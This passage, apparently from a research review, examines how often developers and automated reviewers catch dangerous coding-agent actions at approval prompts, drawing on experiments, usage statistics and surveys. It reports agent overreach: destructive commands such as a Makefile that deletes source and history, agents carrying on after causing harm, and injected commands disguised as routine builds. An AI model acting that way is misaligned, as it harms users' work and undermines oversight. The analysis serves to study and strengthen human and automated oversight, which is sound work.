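A command's appearance can also mislead users about what it does. In an example from the same paper, a user asks Codex to replace one word in a file, and Codex responds with a dense script that checks that the file exists, makes the replacement and searches for the result. The script looks alarming but does exactly what the user wanted. Approving the much simpler-looking `python3 setup.py` allows whatever code that file contains to run.

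### The same command in two workspaces

*Shall We Approve?* gives a clear example of a command that nobody can judge from its text. A user asks an agent to delete the files that an earlier build produced and compile the project again. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. `make` looks up "clean" in a project file called the Makefile and runs the commands listed there.

In workspace B, those commands delete only `build/`, whose contents the next build will recreate. In workspace A, they delete `src/`, which holds the source code, and `.git/`, which holds the local project history a developer would normally use to recover that code. The user's request and the agent's commands are the same in both workspaces.

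Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that people judge permission requests by rules of thumb such as scope, risk, familiarity and whether the action fits the task. These rules don't help users much in catching a dangerous `make clean`, because the command is familiar and fits a request to remove build artifacts.

A stricter user wouldn't be any better at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. Because the prompts are identical, anyone who judges only the prompt will refuse both cases equally often on average. To stop 90% of the dangerous commands in workspaces like A, they would also have to refuse 90% of the harmless ones in workspaces like B. *Shall We Approve?* reports that automated reviewers have much the same problem, and that they fail for lack of visibility, "not for lack of strictness".

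In this case, a developer would only need to read the Makefile first. Checking takes longer if the Makefile calls a script that calls another script, and a compiled program can't be read in the ordinary way. The paper's system, Caper, avoids the problem by running the command in a sandbox and examining what changed.

### Twenty dangerous prompts among 200,000

Even a fully informative prompt is only one of many that a user has to review. Suppose a company has 1,000 developers, each of whom sees 200 approval prompts a day, and one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous. Two hundred a day is high but plausible, since *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who face hundreds in a single session.

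The company's developers see 200,000 prompts a day, of which 20 are dangerous. The table shows how many of those 20 get through at three catch rates. Researchers measured the 5% and 13.6% rates in experiments on people approving agent actions, and the 90% rate represents a very good reviewer.

| Catch rate | Caught per day | Approved per day | Approved per 250-day working year |
|---|---|---|---|
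| 5% | 1 | 19 | 4,750 |
| 13.6% | 2.7 | 17.3 | 4,320 |
| 90% | 18 | 2 | 500 |

The difference between catch rates of 5% and 13.6% matters little to this company. A 90% catch rate would be much better, but two dangerous actions would still get through every day. Whether the company could accept that depends on what those actions do.

At 20 seconds per prompt, each developer would also spend about 67 minutes a day reading approval prompts, or roughly 14% of an eight-hour day. Across the company, that is 1,111 hours a day, or nearly 56 hours of reading for each dangerous prompt.

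False alarms are a further problem. If developers wrongly refused only 1% of the safe prompts, they would refuse about 2,000 a day. Even at the 90% catch rate, fewer than one refusal in 100 would have stopped anything dangerous, so refusing would nearly always look like a mistake to developers.

An individual developer in this company would see a dangerous prompt about once every 50 working days, after thousands of harmless ones. That gives developers little practice at spotting danger, and they may get poor feedback too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the reports where its reaction was known. Most users in those reports noticed the harm immediately, but people can't report harm they never discover, so the true share of users who notice immediately is probably lower.

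### Why ignoring prompts can be rational

Herley argues that it is economically rational for users to reject advice on passwords, web addresses and browser warnings, because following it takes everyone effort every day and benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims. Security experts often describe users who reject this advice as lazy or ignorant.

Under his test, advice is worthwhile only if following it costs less than its benefit, Δp × H, where Δp is how much the advice lowers the yearly chance of harm and H is the cost of that harm. He says experts often settle for showing that the benefit is above zero.

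He applies the test to phishing, using an estimate that 0.37% of users fall victim each year and assuming that each victim loses ten hours cleaning up. That averages 2.22 minutes per user per year. Checking web addresses for a minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, so even if it prevented every attack, it would take about 164 times as much time as it saved. To be worthwhile, it would have to take less than about 0.36 seconds a day.

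Browser warnings about security certificates, which websites use to prove their identity, did even worse. Herley could find no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm. As far as users could tell, the warnings were only an annoyance.

The same test applies to the invented company. Reading every prompt takes 1,111 hours a day. If it catches 18 dangerous actions, each catch takes about 62 hours, so reading saves time only if the average dangerous action would take longer than that to put right. If people spent the same time and caught only 13.6% of the dangerous actions, each catch would take about 408 hours. Many accidents with agents take less time to fix; a deleted build folder, for example, may take a few minutes to recreate.

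But some losses can't be undone. The phishing victim in Herley's analysis loses ten hours and usually gets the money back, since American banks at the time covered nearly all such losses. A coding agent can destroy the only copy of someone's work. Among the reports with a known outcome in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 40% involved losses that the user could not fully recover, and in 23% the loss was total. A password leaked to an attacker can't be made secret again, although the owner can replace it.

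This reply weakens Herley's conclusion for coding agents but doesn't overturn his method. People are more likely to report disasters than small annoyances, so 40% is probably too high for accidents in general. Herley also warns against treating the worst case as the usual one. Irreversible harm makes H larger, perhaps much larger, but someone still has to estimate how often such harm happens, and nobody has a good estimate for most agent actions.

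The developer spends the time reading prompts, but the employer or its customers may suffer most of the loss if a dangerous action gets through. Skipping the prompts could therefore be sensible for the developer even when it is bad for everyone else.

Herley advises respecting people's time, setting priorities and directing effort to those most at risk. For a coding agent, that would mean asking mainly about irreversible actions. Suppose the invented company cut its prompts from 200 to 10 per developer a day and kept all the dangerous ones. The reading time per dangerous prompt would fall from 56 hours to under three. But the harness would have to select the right ten, and it can't distinguish the two `make clean` cases from the command alone.

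## Experiments on people approving agent actions

The catch rates of 5% and 13.6% used for the invented company come from a single experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

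The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053 (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The sampling error on the human figure is about two percentage points either way.

Every tester saw a prompt, and the displayed text contained the danger, so the first two of the five steps in catching a dangerous command mostly succeeded. The failures came in the last three, which were reading the command, understanding it and refusing it. Anthropic doesn't report which of these steps failed. A tester who never looked at the command and one who read it but assumed that a test machine couldn't be harmed would both count as approving it.

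Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, and Anthropic had already cited approval fatigue in March 2026 when it explained how it built auto mode. But each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the two figures compare different people. People who click "yes" quickly get through more prompts, so they may be overrepresented among the late cases. Placing the dangerous prompt at random wouldn't fully remove this problem if only some testers reached 50 prompts.

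Habituation also can't explain most of the failures if testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. Showing fewer routine prompts might return the share they catch to about 17%, but it seems unlikely to raise it anywhere near 89%.

### What the human refusals added

Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people refused six that auto mode allowed. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

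| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The reviewer alone catches 89.0% of the commands. Adding a person to every decision, and stopping a command if either objects, raises this to 89.6%, or 943 commands.

People were worse at catching the commands that the automated reviewer missed than the ones it blocked. They caught 14.6% of the blocked commands but only 5.2% of the missed ones (6 of 116). If people's catches had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. Someone writing a threat model that lists an automated reviewer and a human approver as two layers might multiply their miss rates, which is only valid if the two are independent. The reviewer missed 11.0% of all the commands and people missed 86.4%, so multiplying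 predicts that 9.5%, or about 100 commands, would get past both, but 110 did.

If the two were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. This assumes the 1,053 cases were separate tests, so the evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few commands. Still, it makes sense that a command that looks harmless to a language model would often look harmless to a person too.

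Even if people's misses had been fully independent of the reviewer's, the combined catch rate would have risen only to 90.5%, because people caught so few commands. To reach 99%, they would have had to catch about 91% of the commands that the reviewer missed. A threat model that counts the user as a second layer depends on the share of the reviewer's misses that the user catches, and the user's overall catch rate can be a poor guide to that share.

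### How far the 13.6% figure reaches

Anthropic published these results a week before auto mode became the default, so it was defending a product decision. Its article doesn't list the commands or identify who chose them. If they resembled the ones Anthropic had built auto mode to stop, the 89% would overstate how well auto mode works. The article also doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless commands in the experiment, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

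These gaps matter less for the human figure, since the commands were supposed to be obvious. But the test conditions could have raised or lowered it. The testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own projects, because they had no work of their own to lose. They also knew less about the project than its owner would. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and an attacker would try to make the command look routine, for example by hiding it in a build script that runs with `npm run build`. A developer who misses an overt command in an approval prompt is unlikely to catch a hidden one.

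Anthropic doesn't break down the results by security expertise, which is the biggest gap for judging the assumption that users are security-aware. The "professional testers" could include people who know shell commands very well and people who don't. They caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands on average, which could mean that everyone was equally bad at this or that a small group was good at it. If one tester in ten caught 90% of the dangerous commands, the others would only have to catch about 5% to produce the same average.

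Before the results came out, Anthropic's Cat Wu said that auto mode's risks were far lower than those of "the average human reviewer", in remarks quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The experiment supports a comparison with the average tester. But a threat model that assumes a security-aware user relies on a better-than-average reviewer, and the experiment didn't test such reviewers separately.

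Outside critics have focused on the automated reviewer. Punto Informatico's *Auto mode di Claude Code*, an Italian news report, calls the new default a dangerous choice and reports Willison's view that auto mode needs more testing because more sophisticated attacks might get past it. He may well be right, but weaknesses in the automated reviewer wouldn't change how well the testers reviewed the agent's actions.

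### When a person has the final say

The combined rate of 89.6% assumes that either objection is enough to stop the command. Some systems instead pass suspicious actions to a person, who can still approve them. If people using such a system had responded as they did in Anthropic's experiment, only the 137 commands (13.0%) that drew both objections would have been stopped. That percentage is probably too low, because people who see only suspicious actions might check them more carefully.

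*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people with no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping, with no attacker involved. The agent attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

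Each participant worked under one of three systems. In the first, participants approved or denied every action. In the second, an automated reviewer allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. In the third, participants first wrote a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

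| System | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% |
| Automated reviewer, then the person | 44 | 10.0 | 54% |
| Rules written by the user | 35 | 10.9 | 40% |

The automated reviewer passed all seven overreach actions to the participant, along with only three of the necessary ones. Participants still approved 46% of the overreach actions. Filtering out harmless requests didn't make people stricter in this experiment. A prompt that explained the reviewer's concern might have, but these prompts described each action in the same neutral words as in the first group and didn't recommend an answer.

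Written rules were meant to settle such questions in advance, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. In this group, 148 overreach actions went ahead. People approved 133 of them at a prompt, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Both of the private-information actions were overreach, so a "never" rule for private information would have blocked them without interfering with any task. Ten of the 35 participants chose "never" for that rule, and 23 chose "ask".

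The group with written rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). Its difference from the automated-review group was smaller and wasn't reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but leaving them out gave a similar result.

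It's unclear why people with written rules approved more. Writing the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control, so how in control they felt didn't indicate how much they blocked.

### Why Yan's participants refused more often

In Yan's experiment, people without software backgrounds who had to approve or block each action blocked 60% of the overreach, more than four times the catch rate of Anthropic's professional testers. The two experiments used different kinds of bad action, and some of Yan's were quite mild, so the comparison doesn't show that laypeople are better at this. Of the 34 participants in this group, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the airport call, the group blocked about 68%.

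Yan's participants also had much easier conditions than Anthropic's testers. Seven of the 18 requests were overreach, so a participant who paid attention would soon meet another. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a session that could run past 50 prompts. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, whereas the testers had to read a command. Deciding took only about 142 seconds over the whole simulated day, or roughly eight seconds per prompt.

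These differences are consistent with frequent danger and clear wording helping people refuse, but the tasks also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either factor. For a coding agent, the wording is easier to improve, since nobody would want more dangerous requests. A company could, however, mix in harmless test prompts to keep people alert.

### Checking partway through a task

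Approval prompts usually cover one action at a time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) instead studied when an agent should stop and show the user its progress. They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as travel planning and image editing. When the result was wrong, participants usually retraced the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the work.

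Their model chooses the checkpoints that minimise the total time this takes. In simplified form, the expected time for a possible next checkpoint is:

time to check + P(no error) × time for the remaining steps + P(error) × (time to find, correct and redo the error + time for the remaining steps)

The full version of the model averages over every step at which the first error might have occurred, since an early error means more work to redo. Adding checks takes time when the agent is right but saves time when it is wrong. In the model, a checkpoint is more useful soon after a step where the agent is more likely to fail.

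In the main experiment, 48 participants supervised simulated agents that made mistakes while shopping, editing images or playing a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 265 seconds with a single check at the end and 229 seconds with intermediate checks, a reduction of 13.5%. Each check also took 38% less time, because participants had fewer steps to consider. Most of the time saved was on tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. The extra checks made tasks with late errors 4.5% slower. Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks.

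This is good evidence about when to ask, but not about how often users catch errors. In the model, a user who checks a step can tell whether it is correct. That assumption didn't always hold even in the smaller study, where participants failed to identify an error in five of 40 trials. In the main experiment, six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, far more than a developer would expect from a working tool.

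The model also assumes that the user can repair a mistake by having the agent redo the step. Redoing the step can fix a wrong item in a shopping basket but not a leaked password. Zhou and colleagues recognise this and suggest that future systems could require a check before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

### Where people did better

In some experiments people caught a good share of the problems. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied agents that operate websites on a user's behalf. A dark pattern is an interface design that manipulates the user, such as a consent box that is already ticked. They built 16 tasks, each with one dark pattern, and asked 22 participants to do eight of the tasks alone and to oversee an agent, OpenAI's Operator, on the other eight. Participants watched a recording of the agent's work, which they could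 pause or skip. Letting the recording continue counted as approval.

In Tang and colleagues' figures, people avoided the dark pattern more often when overseeing Operator than when working alone in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often (100%) in four and less often in two, although the paper says oversight reduced the influence of dark patterns in 14. With each task weighted equally, the average avoidance rate was 72% for people working alone and 85% for people overseeing Operator.

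Part of that improvement belongs to Operator. When Tang and colleagues tested it without a human overseer, it avoided the dark pattern in 11 of the tasks. In those tasks, a participant would mostly have needed only to let a good run continue. In the other five, it stopped to ask the user, and the human decision mattered more:

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
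|---|---|---|
| Consent already selected | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded checkbox | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

The average for these five rose from 33% to 54%. This is a real improvement, but each percentage comes from only about 11 people.

Participants often avoided a dark pattern without recognising it. They stopped the task because Operator did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. They reported noticing fewer dark patterns while overseeing the agent than while working alone, because they concentrated on whatever it had selected. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

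Stopping at the first surprise is reasonable and might work against some malicious commands, but it would also stop a lot of harmless work. Every task in this experiment contained a dark pattern, so the experiment couldn't measure how often cautious participants would have refused a website without one.

A newer experiment with a coding agent suggests that people respond well when something visibly goes wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants six small Python tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained an error the checks didn't detect. Participants had read in the instructions that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

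Participants readily noticed the visible failures but found and fixed the silent errors in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

The effect of a visible failure also seemed to wear off quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent errors when the task came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it's weak evidence, but if it holds, one visible failure probably won't keep a developer alert for weeks.

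Catching a silent error in finished code differs from refusing a command, and participants could spend several minutes looking for the error. But like a silent error, a dangerous command that hasn't run yet gives the user no visible failure to react to.

### Security-trained developers at their own work

None of these experiments tested security-trained developers on their own projects, which is the case many threat models assume. The closest evidence on skill comes from Dissanayake and colleagues. Participants who called themselves beginners in Python resolved 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Frequent use of agents made no measurable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and skill in Python doesn't imply knowledge of security. Still, the trend suggests that expertise helps and that experience with agents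 doesn't replace it.

Even the advanced group missed 43% of the errors. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. A developer who faces dozens of approval prompts a day can't spend ten minutes on each one, and so may not be able to apply the expertise they would use in a careful code review.

People working on their own projects could be better or worse at catching an agent's harmful actions. They know which branches matter and have a reason to protect them, but they also have deadlines and have seen the agent behave well many times, which could make them less careful.

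Knowing about security risks may not be enough to make developers review agent actions carefully. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who knew of none. The survey can't establish whether the awareness or the lax review came first, since people who rely heavily on agents may simply hear about more incidents.

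Anthropic's method could be adapted to measure how often security-trained developers catch dangerous commands, because it changes only the text of a prompt and never runs the command shown. Researchers could record each developer's security training, then change one prompt to show a dangerous command at a random moment during several weeks of ordinary work. They should also include some odd but harmless commands, to measure how often developers refuse those. Developers would have to consent, and knowing that a test prompt might appear would probably make them more careful, so the result would be closer to an upper limit than an average. About 100 security-trained developers, with one dangerous prompt each, would be enough to estimate the catch rate to within ten percentage points.

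## Usage records and surveys of developers

The experiments don't show how developers respond to an agent's requests on their own projects. Companies that make coding agents can count what users click during real work, and researchers can ask developers what they do and why. Most published counts come from Anthropic and concern Claude Code.

### What an approval rate can show

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, it reported 97% and argued that a rate this high suggests many users approve prompts reflexively. That may well be true, but a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly all of them were safe.

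Suppose that 100 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous (an invented share). All three of these reviewers approve 97%:

| Reviewer | Dangerous prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every danger, and some safe commands they would do differently | 100 | 200 | 100% |
| Clicks without reading and refuses 3% at random | 3 | 297 | 3% |
| Refuses only when they dislike the agent's approach | 0 | 300 | 0% |

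A 97% approval rate limits the catch rate only if more than 3% of prompts are dangerous. If 10% were dangerous, users could catch at most 30% of them.

Neither of Anthropic's articles gives the share of permission prompts that are dangerous. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers a rough comparison from Anthropic's public API, the service through which other companies build on its models. Claude judged 0.8% of a sample of nearly a million agent actions to be irreversible. Someone who refused all of those and nothing else would have an approval rate of 99.2%. Irreversible actions probably make up a larger share of Claude Code's prompts, since Claude Code doesn't ask about read-only commands, but many irreversible actions are harmless, such as sending a customer an email they expect.

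The rise from 93% to 97% is slightly more informative, because the refusal rate fell by more than half. Users who write allow rules for routine commands should be left with prompts that are less routine, which would normally lower the approval rate. But the agent may also have improved, and people who often refused may have switched to auto mode. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure, so the two may not be comparable.

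Separate refusal rates for dangerous and safe commands would show much more about whether users read commands before approving them. Users who refuse 40% of dangerous commands and 2% of safe ones are clearly reading something, whereas users who refuse 3% of each probably aren't. Very short response times would also be informative, since nobody reads a ten-line script in half a second, but long ones wouldn't show that users had read the command, because they may just have stepped away. Comments users add when they refuse would help too. For example, "wrong folder" shows that the user read the path.

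Some users catch real problems. To test auto mode, Anthropic collected 52 overeager actions from its employees' sessions. It found each one because an employee had refused it or because it was flagged afterwards. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 52 employees refused, or how many similar actions employees approved without anyone noticing.

### Why users reject plans more often

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This at least shows that users don't approve everything they are shown.

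Developers may reject plans more often than permission prompts even if they read both equally carefully. A plan describes how the agent intends to solve the problem, and a developer can dislike it for many reasons unrelated to safety. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a better one. By the time the agent asks to run `npm test`, the developer may have settled on an approach and have little left to object to. Plans are also rarer than prompts, and people who ask for them may be unusually careful or have unusually difficult tasks.

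Interviews support the idea that rejection is part of planning. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Participants described going back and forth with the agent over a plan, questioning its choice of classes or folders, and sometimes writing the crucial piece of code themselves when the agent kept misunderstanding what they wanted.

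Some developers then treated the approved plan as a reliable account of what the agent went on to do. One reported looking only at the plan and the result and not caring "what it does in between". This saves a lot of reading, and it works if the agent follows the plan. But the plan may not reveal what a library's build script does, and an agent that follows an injected instruction halfway through is no longer following the plan. People writing threat models therefore can't treat a 39% rejection rate for plans as evidence that users check commands carefully.

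For a fairer comparison, researchers could insert the same destructive step into a plan for some users and into an approval prompt for others, then measure how often each group objects.

### Prompts that never appear

The 97% figure covers only prompts that users saw. Anthropic also reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule to skip prompts for shell commands, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

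Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program run by an interpreter such as Python or Node. The second kind is hardly narrower than the first, because a Python program can also delete files or send them over the network. Anthropic's wording suggests that both figures are shares of all active users, in which case almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allows nearly anything. If they are shares of the rule writers instead, about 24% of active users have such a rule.

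A user who writes the rule `python:*` may only have wanted to stop approving test scripts. Anthropic says many users set up such blanket rules for convenience. Auto mode ignores the ones it recognises as broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point turned on bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure combines two very different decisions, since choosing "don't ask again" for `npm test` is far narrower than switching off the prompts. More worrying, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. If dangerous actions were spread evenly across sessions, users who refused every dangerous prompt they saw would still miss about a quarter of those actions.

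Some of those sessions may have run in isolated containers, where Anthropic recommends using bypass mode. The published figures don't separate these from sessions on a developer's main machine. The figures also predate auto mode becoming the default, so the current share may be quite different.

### Sessions flagged for safety review

Anthropic also tried to compare the harm that occurred under manual approval and under auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action and, separately, on how severe the harm was. A severity of 0 meant something like overwriting a scratch file, and 10 meant something like leaking a company's entire source code.

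Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Severity 7 means something like deleting rows from a production database. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so the comparison would be misleading if the safety systems flagged manual and auto mode sessions at different rates. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. This could happen if, for example, actions that auto mode blocked still caused flags. The bias could also run the other way and understate auto mode's advantage.

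Users also chose their mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. If they follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more chances to damage a production database than auto mode sessions, however carefully people review. Even in a manual session, an allow rule may have let the harmful command run without asking the user, so the comparison may measure the effect of people's settings as well as their attention.

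The model-made grades could repeat an error found in auto mode's own reviews. Anthropic examined cases that auto mode had missed and found that the reviewing model had usually identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. A grading model with the same weakness would record such actions as explicitly requested, and auto mode's total would leave out the harm.

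The result is still some evidence in auto mode's favour, and it agrees with the experiment on 1,053 testers. But Anthropic gives no session counts, so readers can't calculate the sampling error, and the comparison can't establish that manual approval caused the extra harm. It also doesn't show how a careful reviewer would have done. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every action carefully.

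### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Usage records rarely show what a developer was thinking, so researchers have also surveyed developers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports an August and September 2026 survey of 203 developers on how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of these developers, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, external APIs or connected tools.

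Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. This small difference could easily be due to chance. A team's good code reviews are therefore not enough to justify assuming, in a threat model, that its members also read approval prompts.

One explanation is that code reviewers can return to the changed lines as often as necessary after the agent has finished, while developers answering an approval prompt have to predict, in the middle of a task, what a command will do. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of changes) reported more care with four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. The paper suggests that a diff gives them something concrete to check. Another possibility is that cautious people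 both inspect diffs and take more care with risky actions.

The "at least one type" figure makes skipping close review sound more universal than it is. For each type, at least 21% of respondents often skipped it. If skipping review for one type were unrelated to skipping it for another, at least 81% of developers would often do so for at least one of the seven types, but only 64% did. The habit is therefore concentrated among some developers, while about a third say they don't often skip close review for any type. Some of these may be the security-aware users that threat models assume, though the survey didn't test whether they could recognise a dangerous action.

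Developers who knew about the risks were more likely to often approve agents' actions without close review. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavier use of agents doesn't seem to fully explain the difference, which persisted after adjusting for how often and how long respondents had used them. The adjusted odds were 2.76 times as high for the aware group (95% confidence interval: 1.32 to 5.78). The interval is wide partly because only 46 developers in the comparison knew of no incidents.

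The paper suggests that developers may have shifted their attention from approving actions to watching the agent work, or may have become habituated to repeated requests. Habituation could explain careless approval in general, but it doesn't obviously explain why people who know about incidents are more careless than people who don't, unless they also see more prompts per session, which the survey didn't measure.

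A third possibility is that people who know about incidents are more honest about their own lapses, or more likely to notice them. That might also help explain why developers of safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action. The two groups could behave alike and differ only in what they report. The survey can't rule this out because it didn't record what anyone clicked.

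### Watching the agent instead

Anthropic's autonomy study of Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026 gives some support to the idea that attention moves elsewhere. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

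Anthropic concludes that experienced users may still be overseeing the agent, by letting it work and stepping in when something needs correcting. This is a plausible way for a competent person to use a tool, and it would mean that a low refusal rate understates how closely they watch.

Three things weaken this evidence. Anthropic reports the two trends separately, so the people who interrupt most may not be the ones who approve everything automatically. It included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day and may have been unusual from the start. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of how closely users watch the agent.

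The reasons for interrupting matter more for security. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Preventing a dangerous action isn't among the five reasons Anthropic lists, although the list isn't complete and some corrections may have prevented harm.

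Developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* gave similar answers. Fifty-seven percent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Sixty-five percent had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, but only 34% had done so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Most of the interventions on record are about getting the right result, though this may be because risky commands are rarer than misunderstandings.

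The same survey gives a more direct reason to doubt that developers shift their vigilance elsewhere. If they did, those who gave the agent more freedom should compensate with other safeguards, such as restricting its access. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found no sign of this in any of the 110 combinations of activity and safeguard it tested. Developers who gave the agent more autonomy also tended to approve more without close review. The survey didn't settle whether developers who watch the output read prompts less closely, which the paper leaves as a hypothesis for later research.

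Dhanorkar and colleagues looked at oversight across the whole task and identified four forms of it:

- setting limits before the task, for example by listing files the agent must never delete;
- planning the work with the agent;
- monitoring the agent while it works;
- reviewing the result afterwards.

Most participants never actively looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked, and the few who checked its logs only skimmed them. Participants noticed trouble mainly through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect participants monitored so little because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Experienced users may watch longer tasks more closely, but the interviews provide little evidence that they do.

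Other developers report more active supervision. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, though 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose both answers, and many people probably do both, depending on the task.

Watching an agent closely can't replace approval prompts for every kind of danger. A developer who sees the agent editing the wrong file can stop it and undo the edit, but a command that uploads a key may finish before the developer has read it. Watching is therefore better suited to work that goes wrong gradually and can be reversed.

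### What developers look at

Respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey also differed in how they handled approval prompts. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. Some looked for one detail, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%).

Most people checked some requests more carefully than others: 76.6% did so when a request was to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% when it was unexpected. This extra care may help them catch destructive commands, but it is less likely to help with injected ones, which an attacker can make look routine.

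A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but, after seeing many similar requests, "stopped caring". Another said a three-hour deadline meant generating the code, testing it and shipping it without reading it. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, since it may reflect fatigue or time pressure. A system that learned from these approvals could turn a tired or rushed decision into a permanent rule.

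In the survey, 61.7% of developers said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 58.9% ruled out access to email or other personal information, and 56.1% ruled out root or `sudo` access, which gives a command control over the whole machine. Only 23.4% would never allow deletion, although 69.2% were less willing to allow it than other actions. That makes sense because software work involves deleting many files, which version control can often restore.

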